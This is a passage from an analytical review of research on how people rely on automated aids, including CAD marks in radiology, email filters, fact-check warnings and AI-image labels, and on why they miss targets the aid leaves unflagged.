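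The difficult cancers make up a tenth of all cancers in the table but about two-fifths of those the software misses. This alone would make readers do worse on unmarked cancers than on marked ones. Splitting the cases into two classes helps separate that effect from the missing mark's, but may not do so completely. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class may still contain easier cases, which both reader and software tend to find, and harder ones, which both tend to miss. In that case, the gap between 40% and 90% could appear even if the marks had no influence on the reader.

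An aid that influences its users may benefit some people and harm others. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid could reduce the risk for the average patient but increase it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group. This could happen if the software missed more disease in that group and doctors relied on the absence of an alert equally for everyone. A hospital that looked only at its total number of missed cancers would see the improvement but not the added risk to that group.

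### Bias or a sensible use of attention

Checking unflagged items less can be rational, so researchers disagree about whether omission errors show a bias. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on whether the concept is useful to accident investigators, quotes a 2000 paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki. They objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator and argued that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying how often an ideal operator would check.

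In a 2003 paper, Moray called monitoring complacent when it is too infrequent, sceptical when it is too frequent, and "eutactic" when it is well judged. Even a eutactic monitor, who makes every worthwhile check and no others, will miss some targets.

Alberdi and colleagues take a similar view and call the sensible form of the habit "normative reliance". People who use a sensitive tool correctly learn that an item with no prompt is probably harmless, so they search it less. They are especially likely to do this when examining every prompt already takes more time than they have. (Normative reliance can also take the form of a higher response threshold.)

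Alberdi and colleagues connect this learning with the large number of false prompts, but by the odds rule the high hit rate is what justifies it. Achieving that hit rate often means accepting false prompts. Alberdi and colleagues advise designers to look for the best trade-off and not to assume that they can eliminate the harm, since some of these reactions may be part of how people normally deal with cues and alarms.

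The strongest opposing evidence comes from experiments in which checking took little effort. Skitka's students missed far more of the unannounced events with the aid than without it, and steered no better with it, even though accurate instruments were in plain view. Wickens and Dixon's point about saving attention may well be right for a busy cockpit, but it does not explain this result very well.

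Still, looking at one gauge means not looking at something else, so it isn't obvious how many glances would have been enough. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, tried to calculate this for a similar task. Their 24 participants had to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, keep two fuel tanks at the right level and watch four engine gauges, all equally important. Automation corrected most gauge faults, and participants had to correct the rest. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The automation corrected 14 of them in every block for one group and nine for another. For two other groups, it switched between 14 and nine from block to block.

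To find the best way to divide attention, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at each part of the screen at fixed intervals, measured how much they missed, and calculated which combination of intervals had the lowest total penalty. The best schedule was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds, and it was nearly the same at both levels of reliability. Real participants could not quite follow this schedule because they also had to look down at the keyboard, so it was a reference point rather than a target.

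Eye tracking showed that the group with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the other groups did, and less than the model recommended. This group also detected the smallest share of failures. Bagheri and Jamieson decided against calling this complacency, because researchers expect complacency to grow as people spend longer with reliable automation. This group's monitoring got worse over the first three blocks but then improved. By the eighth of the twelve blocks it was about as good as the other groups', although the group's detection rate remained lower.

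The benchmark is open to question because it penalizes misses by the share of failures missed, so missing two out of two counts as much as missing seven out of seven. This is largely why the model's optimal number of looks is the same at both levels of reliability. If every missed failure does the same damage, as in the rule for when a check is worthwhile, two failures per block justify fewer looks than seven. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that looking is less rewarding when the automation rarely fails, and that their model penalizes fruitless looks only indirectly. If the benchmark were based on the number of failures, the group with reliable automation might have been much closer to the ideal.

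But their results also give some support to those who see a bias. A person who followed the recommended schedule could do all three tasks almost perfectly, so looking at the gauges more often need not have made performance on the other tasks much worse. Bagheri and Jamieson question whether there was any need to automate the gauges.

The evidence is mixed on whether people simply trust automation too much, which should make them depend too much on good and bad aids alike. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on work by Wickens and Dixon among others, people may keep depending on an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

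People often fail to get the full benefit of a good aid. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, participants did a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results fell far short of the best possible and came closest to those of a model in which people defer to the aid half the time. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people adjust their response threshold in the direction of an aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should. These aids gave a diagnosis, and people might respond differently to the absence of an alert.

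People who adjust in the right direction but don't know an aid's error rates very well would probably depend too much on poor aids and too little on good ones. Error rates are hard to learn from everyday experience. A clerk who opens 50 unflagged messages a day would receive a malicious one about every 39 working days if the filter caught 95% of malicious messages, and about every 197 if it caught 99%. She might not recognise it. Strigini and colleagues suspect that screening readers see too few of their software's misses to notice if the rate changes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are complacent as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. The difficulty of learning error rates from experience may be part of the reason.

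A near miss on a British railway in 2015 shows how little experience it can take to reassure people. Aerossurance reports that a team of track workers near Doncaster had walked back along the line without incident while trains were running, and after lunch assumed they could safely do so again. All of them later agreed that complacency had been a factor. One safe walk is very weak evidence that a route is safe, because accidents would be rare even on an unsafe one. Similarly, a week of harmless unflagged mail is weak evidence that a filter is reliable.

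The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes replacing the label "complacency" with two more specific explanations, that people don't perceive a risk or that they perceive it and accept it. This distinction fits the rule for when a check is worth making. A clerk who thinks an unflagged request for new bank details is as safe as any other unflagged message underestimates the probability of a loss. A clerk who knows the request is riskier but approves it because the loss would fall on someone else has the probability right but ignores most of the loss. The sensible-neglect defence covers neither clerk, but only the first has misjudged how much evidence the absence of an alert provides.

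## What people take an unmarked email, link or headline to mean

Few people who use an email filter know its hit rate, so they have to guess what the absence of a warning means. Their guess depends on what they think the filter does. A clerk who believes it stops every attack will take an unmarked message to be safe, but one who believes it only scans attachments has much less reason to assume that.

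### Confidence in the employer's filter

Some people who fall for malicious email say afterwards that they had counted on their employer's security. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, studied a unit of about 70 people at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Between 2012 and 2016, the unit's security officer sent it 15 simulated phishing emails, harmless imitations of the messages attackers use to steal information or install malicious software. The system recorded who clicked, and after each of the last three emails the researchers asked people why.

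Those three emails were a voicemail notice (11.6% of recipients fell for it), an unpaid invoice (20.5%) and an order confirmation (9.1%). One person who clicked "thought NIST security system can filter phishing emails", and another mentioned the firewall. A third hardly ever received spam and concluded that NIST was stopping it, though a lack of spam is weak evidence that carefully made attacks are stopped too. People who had not clicked often said that some phishing emails would always get through.

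The contrast between the two groups rests on 22 survey responses from people who clicked and 58 from people who didn't. Greene and colleagues quote some of these responses but don't give counts for the contrast. Those who clicked answered after learning that they had failed a test, when the filter was a convenient excuse. The two people who mentioned the filter and the firewall were answering the first survey, which had no question about security measures, while the quoted non-clickers answered later surveys that asked about those measures directly. Some of the people who clicked might have given an equally cautious answer to the same question.

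Greene and colleagues mainly explain the clicking by how well an email fitted people's work, rather than by their confidence in the filter. The invoice mostly fooled staff who dealt with payments and worried that they had missed one. Confidence in the filter may have made it easier to act on that worry, but the study can't show how much difference it made.

It also doesn't show that the staff overrated the filter. The security officer had arranged for the test emails to get past the institute's firewalls and filters. In one earlier exercise, the spam filter put the email in people's spam folders anyway, and only one person clicked (1.6%, compared with 49.3% for the most successful email). So the people who clicked may have correctly believed that the filter stopped most such messages, and their only mistake may have been feeling sure about this particular one.

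Employees in a 2014 study by Caputo and colleagues described the same confidence. According to the review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), they said they were more willing to click on links on company computers than on their own because they felt protected by the corporate firewall. Greene and colleagues note that Caputo's team interviewed 27 people, and that most of those who hadn't clicked could no longer remember the test emails. The interviews are therefore better evidence of general attitudes than of what people were thinking when they received the emails.

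The University of Sussex news release *Plenty more phish* (2020) describes a study in which employees wrongly assumed that their employer's controls intercepted all phishing emails. It also suggests that such controls may make employees more likely to fall for scams. To establish that effect on behaviour, and not only the mistaken belief, researchers would have to compare people with and without the controls.

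People could judge a filter more accurately if they had better information about its reliability. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, distinguish between reading an explicit description of how reliable a phishing warning is and learning this through experience over time. A related project, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, varied both kinds of information and whether the aid tended towards misses or false alarms. Participants who learned from experience received feedback on their choices, whereas office workers usually get neither reliable feedback nor a stated hit rate.

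### What a clean scan covers

Users can also be wrong about what a filter looks for. A malware scan searches a message for malicious software, typically in its attachments and sometimes behind its links. Suppose the accounts clerk receives a plain email asking her to pay a supplier's next invoice into a new account. The email has no attachment, link or malware, so the scan correctly passes it. But the scan doesn't test whether the request is genuine, so the result doesn't change the odds of fraud.

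In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), participants judged emails and explained their decisions. Some felt safer when an email carried a notice that an external tool had scanned it. One had never heard of the tool, but trusted the email more because the notice meant "no virus on this email". This participant understood the scan quite well, but still took it as a reason to trust the whole message.

A notice like this is an explicit reassurance, which is different from the absence of an alert. It is also part of the email, so an attacker can type it in. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) reports the same sense of security, and found that some people also trusted emails containing advice on avoiding phishing. One participant explained, "Fake emails usually don't give you methods to identify fake emails". The paper presents the influence of such notices as a hypothesis, so it does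 not establish how many more people would act on an email because of one.

Some users also have too narrow an idea of the threat. In the NIST exercises, several people trusted the voicemail email because it didn't ask for personal information. They were thinking of phishing as a way to steal passwords, but the email imitated an attack that installs malware. People who think of phishing this way could accurately judge how well a filter stops password theft and still be exposed to other kinds of phishing.

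The people who weren't fooled often used information that a filter would not normally have. They looked for the supposed sender of the invoice in the staff directory and couldn't find her. They saw that the voicemail light on their phone was off, or remembered that they had no authority to buy anything. One person worked out that the sales tax on the order was higher than Maryland's 6%. Other clues were in the email itself, such as a misspelt company name in the sender's address. A filter could be built to detect a misspelling, but it would need a lot of information about the office's business to determine whether an invoice was due.

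### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post on social media, so an unmarked headline may have passed a check or never had one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones slightly more.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. A control group saw no warnings. The others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook was using at the time, on six of the false headlines, chosen at random.

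On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 in the control group, 0.187 when they had a warning and 0.229 when only other headlines did. The average rating of true headlines, which never had warnings, rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Across true and false headlines, the increase for unmarked headlines was about a third of the decrease for marked ones. Both effects were small, and Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people did not notice the warnings or understand them. The increase for unmarked headlines was about the same whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics.

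The second study used a more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. It had 1,568 participants, who all said they were sometimes willing to share political content. They saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

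| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect with a model of a reasonable reader, who starts with some belief that a headline is true and some view of how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and to have made a mistake. If fact-checkers mark only the headlines they find false, an unmarked headline might be one they have verified, so the reader should believe it a little more. If they also mark the headlines they find true, an unmarked one must be unchecked, so the reader has no reason to believe it more or less than before.

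The model fits the design of the second study well. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and explained which results would get a stamp. When only false headlines were stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with half of all the headlines. It was therefore reasonable for people to trust unstamped headlines more, and the harm came from their also trusting the four false ones more. When both true and false headlines were stamped, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so the absence of a stamp gave no information about whether a headline was true.

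*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) overstates the persistence of the implied truth effect when it says, in its literature review, that the effect survives an explanation of the labelling policy. In their second study, Pennycook and colleagues explained to people that unstamped headlines included some that had passed a check, which is a reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Explaining that most unmarked headlines had never been checked might have a quite different effect.

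Participants' own accounts also support the model. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that the unstamped headlines had passed a check. Under the rules they had read, some of those headlines had been verified and others had not been checked, but the survey did not offer this as an answer, and only 6.3% wrote it in. So the 38.3% probably includes some people who understood the rules and picked the closest option. Misunderstanding is clearer in the group that saw both stamps, where 16.0% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, although the instructions ruled this out.

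The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect but also made people less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, including true ones. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy. For example, people may worry about how it looks to share an unverified story when verified ones are available.

Partial labelling does more good than harm only if it covers enough of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third get a warning, the average false headline will gain credibility. In their second study, warnings lowered willingness to share the false headlines that had them by 13.7 percentage points and raised it for those that didn't by 6.4, so the two effects balance when 32% of false headlines have a warning. In the first study, they balance at about 26%.

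Both figures assume that unmarked headlines gain as much when coverage is low as when it is high. A reader who knew that fact-checkers had examined only one headline in 20 would have little reason to trust the rest more, and Pennycook and colleagues accept that the effect may then be smaller. But readers of a real news feed don't usually know what share of headlines has been checked, and that share changes over time. In 2017, according to a leaked email, Facebook took more than three days to add the warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story, and the story circulated unmarked in the meantime. Partisan stories that distort real events may never get a warning, because fact-checkers generally reserve it for plain falsehoods.

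### Labels on AI-generated images

More recent experiments have looked for the same effect with labels on AI-generated images, with mixed results. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025. Six had authentic news photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

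Either label lowered the rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of that drop. The gain was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, where extra trust does harm. The gain for AI images was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference between the two gains, so it is not good evidence that people can tell the two kinds of image apart. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to settle the question.

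*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Labels made people less likely to believe posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

*It Works When It Works*, another preprint, found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. Its explanation is that seeing some labelled images led people to infer that unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made them more sceptical of images in general, and the two reactions cancelled out. This is plausible, and it could explain why results differ between studies. An experiment that varies only whether people see labels can measure their total effect directly, but separating the two reactions takes further assumptions.

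Scepticism about unlabelled images seems to be common. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought that even the real photograph was synthetic, so they did not take the lack of a label as proof that it was authentic.

Some people also think an AI label covers more than it does. It shows how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 participants, using true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.

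The second result differs from the implied truth effect, in which the unmarked false headlines were ones that fact-checkers had missed. This time the images were labelled correctly, since a human-made image should not have an AI label. Participants mistakenly treated a label about origin as a label about truth, much as an email user might treat a virus scan as a check for fraud. Better detection of AI images would not correct this mistake, and could make it worse if it gave people more confidence in the labels.

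In practice, a missing AI label is weak evidence even that an image was made without AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that most social media platforms rely on users to declare AI-generated content. Several platforms also read metadata that some AI tools attach to their output, but taking a screenshot removes it. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled them inconsistently.

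### From belief to action

Almost all the evidence about headlines and images comes from ratings or stated intentions. Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' second study said which headlines they would consider sharing, but did not share them. The researchers cite a study by Mosleh and colleagues, which found that Twitter users more often shared the political headlines that people said they would share. That finding makes stated intentions a more believable guide to which headlines will spread, but it doesn't show that a missing warning would increase real sharing by 6.4 percentage points.

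Adena and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by recording demand for the news outlet's newsletter. Average demand changed little with the type of picture, but it was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-generated, even when the photograph was real. They conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. But the experiment controlled only which picture people saw, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been both more likely to suspect its photographs and less interested in its newsletter.

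Greene and colleagues recorded real clicks in phishing exercises, as did *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study in which employees who fell for a simulated attack could see a training page. The training made employees more susceptible to phishing, possibly because the page reassured them. The study's questionnaire listed "the organization is protecting me from bad emails" as a possible reaction to the page, and someone who felt that way might take the next unmarked message to be safe.

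None of these studies directly observed how closely people examined unmarked items. The NIST staff described their own checks, such as looking up a sender, but nobody watched them do it or counted the emails they didn't check. Direct observation matters because a person can hold an accurate belief about a filter and not apply it to a particular message. Everyone in the NIST unit had yearly security training and knew that the unit was taking part in phishing tests, so they had reason to expect malicious-looking email, but a fifth of them opened the invoice.

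## How alerts draw the search away from unmarked places

Alberdi and colleagues use a causal diagram to trace three ways an aid could make people miss more targets: people may search less, raise their response threshold, or give the aid's prompts too much weight. Someone who gives the prompts too much weight might drop an earlier suspicion because the aid gave no prompt. Under the rules of the breast-screening study, a reader who had decided to recall a woman for more tests was not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the software's marks.

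Any one of several things in the diagram can reduce the search. False alarms can do this by using up time. Radiologists tend to want an explanation for every mark the software makes, and pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine and urgent. A clerk who spends two minutes on each of the 65 warnings in the first invented example will spend more than two hours on them, leaving less time for the other 935 messages even if she thinks the filter is useless.

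People can also learn, correctly, that unmarked items are usually harmless, or they can hand responsibility over to the aid. Alberdi and colleagues think handing over responsibility depends on whether people trust the aid more than their own ability at a particular task, but add that it can happen without trust. They compare it to "social loafing", in which people make less effort because others share the work. Readers who are unsure about a difficult image and have no better source of information may rely on software they don't think much of. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect.

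So asking people how much they trust an aid won't reliably show how thoroughly they search. The diagram doesn't show this either, because it is a set of conjectures, which Alberdi and colleagues say is probably incomplete, and it doesn't quantify the effects. To find out which causes matter, researchers need experiments that vary them one at a time or record what people look at.

### Competing tasks and steady automation

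Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied two of the likely causes, how much else people had to do and how steady the automation's performance was. Forty people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

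After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This fits Wickens and Dixon's argument about saving attention.

People would understandably look less often at automation that is constantly good, but it is less clear why they would neglect automation that is constantly poor. Perhaps they settle into a routine when the automation's reliability doesn't change. Bagheri and Jamieson's later eye-tracking study, which used a very similar task, suggests a simpler explanation, that people respond to an aid's record. The people whose automation was constantly good looked at the gauges least. Both experiments compared different kinds of automation, so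 neither shows how many failures people would have missed without automation.

A long run of correct output doesn't always reduce checking. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an aid offered a diagnosis. Students could test the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to reveal their hidden readings. They also had other duties, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

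In the second of two experiments, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 accepted it after 20 correct ones. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect. The students' trust in the aid rose as it kept being right, but the number of necessary readings they opened did not change significantly.

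The difference may arise because the alarm signalled to these students when to check. In the flight simulation, nothing signalled a malfunction that the automation missed, so people had to keep checking the gauges unprompted. Omission errors usually arise in situations like the flight simulation. The clerk, for example, gets no signal for when to examine an unflagged message. Both experiments were also short. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits that develop over months or years at work have only a few hours to develop in a laboratory.

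In the first experiment, the students sensibly saved effort by gradually opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of those they needed. But they were less thorough with the most complicated faults, which they could confirm only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these adjustments.

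If people do the same with unflagged mail, the clerk will keep glancing at senders' addresses long after she has stopped phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. But only the phone call would expose a request sent from a supplier's hijacked account.

### When people stop searching an image

Searching an image thoroughly is hard even without an aid. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can rarely check every item methodically. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research in which people looked at a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where their eyes had been, and did no better than when they guessed.

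People have to decide when to stop searching without knowing how much they have left unexamined. If an aid has put three boxes on an image, dealing with the third can feel like finishing the job, and a reader who has skipped a corner may not realise it. In their title, Moher and colleagues link early quitting to how relevant a cue is, and a box from a cancer detector is highly relevant to someone looking for cancer.

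The problem is worse when targets are rare. *The message matters*, a study of how computer-aided detection affects the search for rare cancers, cites many experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common, and research that found the same effect among expert mammogram readers in a clinic.

A good aid makes unflagged targets even rarer, as the mail filter did in the earlier example. Even people who ignore the filter's reputation might therefore miss a larger share of the malicious messages it doesn't flag, because they have got used to seeing so few. This is an inference from the research on rare targets, and an experiment would need to separate this effect from that of the missing alert itself.

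The rarity of targets also makes some reader studies harder to interpret. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* warns that people search differently for rare targets than for common ones. It therefore gives limited weight to an experiment that tested ways of presenting the software's marks, because cancers were common in that experiment.

People's beliefs about the software seem to matter, as well as how much a bright mark draws the eye. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that readers relied too much on detection software, but less so if they knew about its drawbacks beforehand. If the marks only captured attention, that knowledge should have made little difference.

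### Eye tracking with and without boxes

Eye tracking can show directly whether marks draw the search away from the rest of an image, but the results so far conflict. In a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and reports a different one for chest X-rays.

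Three radiologists, with between one and 11 years of experience, each read 180 chest X-rays twice. Of these, 120 showed a single nodule or mass. In the first session, boxes correctly marked 96 of the 120 lesions and also appeared on some harmless structures. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves but told the radiologists that an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity had drawn them, which matched the boxes' actual performance. In the second session, at least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

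On the X-rays with a correctly boxed lesion, the radiologists found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner when they could see the box. They then kept looking, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. If boxes cut the search short, one would expect less time and coverage. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time and coverage may have been due to unfamiliarity with the task.

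These gaze figures also leave out the 24 lesions that had no box. Twelve were on X-rays with no box, and the other 12 were on X-rays where a box marked something harmless. Subtracting each radiologist's results for the correctly boxed lesions from their results for all lesions gives the number of unboxed lesions they found.

| Unboxed lesions found | Session without boxes | Session with boxes |
|---|---|---|
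| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| All three | 41 of 72 (57%) | 32 of 72 (44%) |

Average performance on the unboxed lesions fell by 13 percentage points when boxes appeared elsewhere in the session, but only because of Radiologist 2. The other two radiologists did slightly better. Three readers are too few to tell how common Radiologist 2's pattern is, but the result shows that an average can hide a very large effect on one person, as Alberdi and colleagues warned after their mammogram study.

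Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader, with a median of about five seconds on a correctly boxed X-ray, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others, and covered the least of the lungs, at 53%. The same radiologist covered only 47% without boxes, so the measured change was an increase in searching, which does not explain the misses. The search may have been shorter on X-rays without a correct box, but the main gaze analysis did not include those X-rays.

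Reduced search may not be the right explanation. On the 48 healthy X-rays that had no box in either session, Radiologist 2 made 17 mistakes in the session without boxes and one in the session with them. Someone who searched just as hard but wanted stronger evidence before reporting an unboxed spot would also make fewer mistakes on healthy X-rays and miss more unboxed lesions.

In this experiment, two-thirds of all the X-rays showed a lesion, compared with 12 of the 60 that had no box. A radiologist who understood those odds could reasonably have searched an X-ray with no box a little less, but a one-in-five chance of a lesion was far too high to justify ignoring it.

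### Boxes on thousands of video frames

In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, two endoscopists, each with more than five years' experience reading capsule videos, shared 249 videos from six hospitals. One read the first half with the AI's boxes and the second half without, and the other did the reverse. When they had the boxes, they still had to review the entire video, not just the marked frames.

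With the AI, the readers found 98.8% of the known lesions, compared with 86.4% without it, but they recorded none that the AI had not boxed. Their average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes.

There may have been very few unflagged lesions for them to find, so the result doesn't establish that they had stopped searching the unmarked parts of the video. The AI drew 365,959 boxes, or about 1,470 per video, because the researchers had set it to mark even very low-confidence findings. Nearly two-thirds of the boxes did not correspond to a confirmed lesion. The rest came to about 86 boxes per lesion, since the same lesion can appear in many frames. A lesion would have gone unflagged only if the AI had missed it in every frame.

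The 18 lesions that readers missed with the AI could help to settle the question, because the conventional readings found all of them. If the AI didn't box these lesions, the readers who used it found none of the 18 on their own. If it did, the readers overlooked or dismissed the boxes, and neither kind of reading found a lesion that the AI had missed. The study doesn't report whether the AI boxed them. It says that the missed lesions were often near the edge of the picture, only partly visible, or close to bubbles or debris, and that these conditions are difficult for the AI. That makes it more likely that the AI didn't box them, but a person could easily dismiss a boxed lesion in a murky picture too.

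Even if none of the 18 had a box, the count would exaggerate the harm. The total included only lesions found in at least one of the two readings. An unboxed lesion missed in both would not appear in the results, so a score of 18 out of 18 makes conventional reading look better than it was.

The shorter reading time suggests that readers searched some parts of the videos less. With the AI, they had to deal with an average of almost two boxes per second of reading, yet they still finished sooner. The researchers think that the boxes helped readers focus on suspicious areas, and that this was a main reason for the time saved. They also say that doctors must continue to review unflagged segments because the AI can miss lesions. Doctors can do both only up to a point, because focusing on the boxes leaves them less attention for the rest of the video.

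The researchers designed the study to compare detection and reading time, not to test for omission errors. Such a test would need a known set of lesions that the AI had failed to box.

### Looking but not seeing

The simulation that Manzey and colleagues used was also well suited to studying "looking but not seeing", in which a person looks at the evidence but misses what it shows. A reading stayed visible for only ten seconds after a click, so the computer logged exactly which readings each student opened.

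In the first experiment, 56 students managed faults with one of three versions of an aid or with no aid. The simplest version only gave a diagnosis. Another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student confirmed its diagnosis. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen students accepted it, with no significant difference between versions. Of the students without an aid, 92.9% diagnosed the same fault correctly.

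Seven of the 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed, which matches the reduced search in Alberdi and colleagues' diagram. The other 11 had opened all of them. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and the students had enough training to understand them.

The students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about the same time as before. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading in the earlier blocks, so the students who went wrong were not just the ones who always hurried. But the extra time may have been a result of noticing the error, since anyone who notices that a reading doesn't fit will look at it for longer. The difference therefore doesn't show that looking longer would have helped the other students catch the error.

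In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked them which readings they had checked and what those readings showed. Eleven of the 88 students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

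Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but they would have seen a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have taken in so little that they saw what they expected. Or they may have seen the reading properly, forgotten it, and inferred it from the diagnosis. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been there could have done either. The students were questioned immediately after the decision, so they had little time to forget, but four students are too few to rule that out.

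All of these were commission errors, since the aid gave students a wrong diagnosis, which shaped what they expected to find. The absence of an alert suggests only that nothing is wrong, so its effect could well be weaker. But Manzey and colleagues cite similar findings from tasks in which people monitor automation without an explicit wrong diagnosis. In a flight simulator study by Sarter and colleagues, for example, pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

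If the same thing happens with unflagged items, records of what people looked at will overstate how much they checked. A log might record that the accounts clerk opened the sender's details on every unflagged payment request, but not whether she noticed that one address was a letter off. An employer could find out as Manzey and colleagues did, by stopping her right after a decision and asking what the address was.

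## How the threshold for acting rises where no alert appears

An accounts clerk may notice that a sender's address is one letter off and still let the message through, because the filter gave no alert and she now needs stronger evidence before she acts. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates this response threshold from a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items.

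### Sensitivity and the optimal threshold

The theory places each item on a single scale based on everything a person can tell about it. For email, the scale might run from ordinary to suspicious. Malicious messages score higher on average than genuine ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response threshold is the point on the scale above which the person treats an item as a target. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false reports but more missed targets, and only better sensitivity can reduce both.

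A threshold can also be a ratio. If the clerk's threshold is 10, she reports a message when what she sees in it is at least 10 times as likely in a malicious message as in a genuine one. Reporting pays when:

chance it is malicious × gain from reporting a malicious message > chance it is genuine × cost of reporting a genuine one

Both chances take account of what she has seen. Seeing the evidence multiplies the odds by that same ratio, so rearranging gives:

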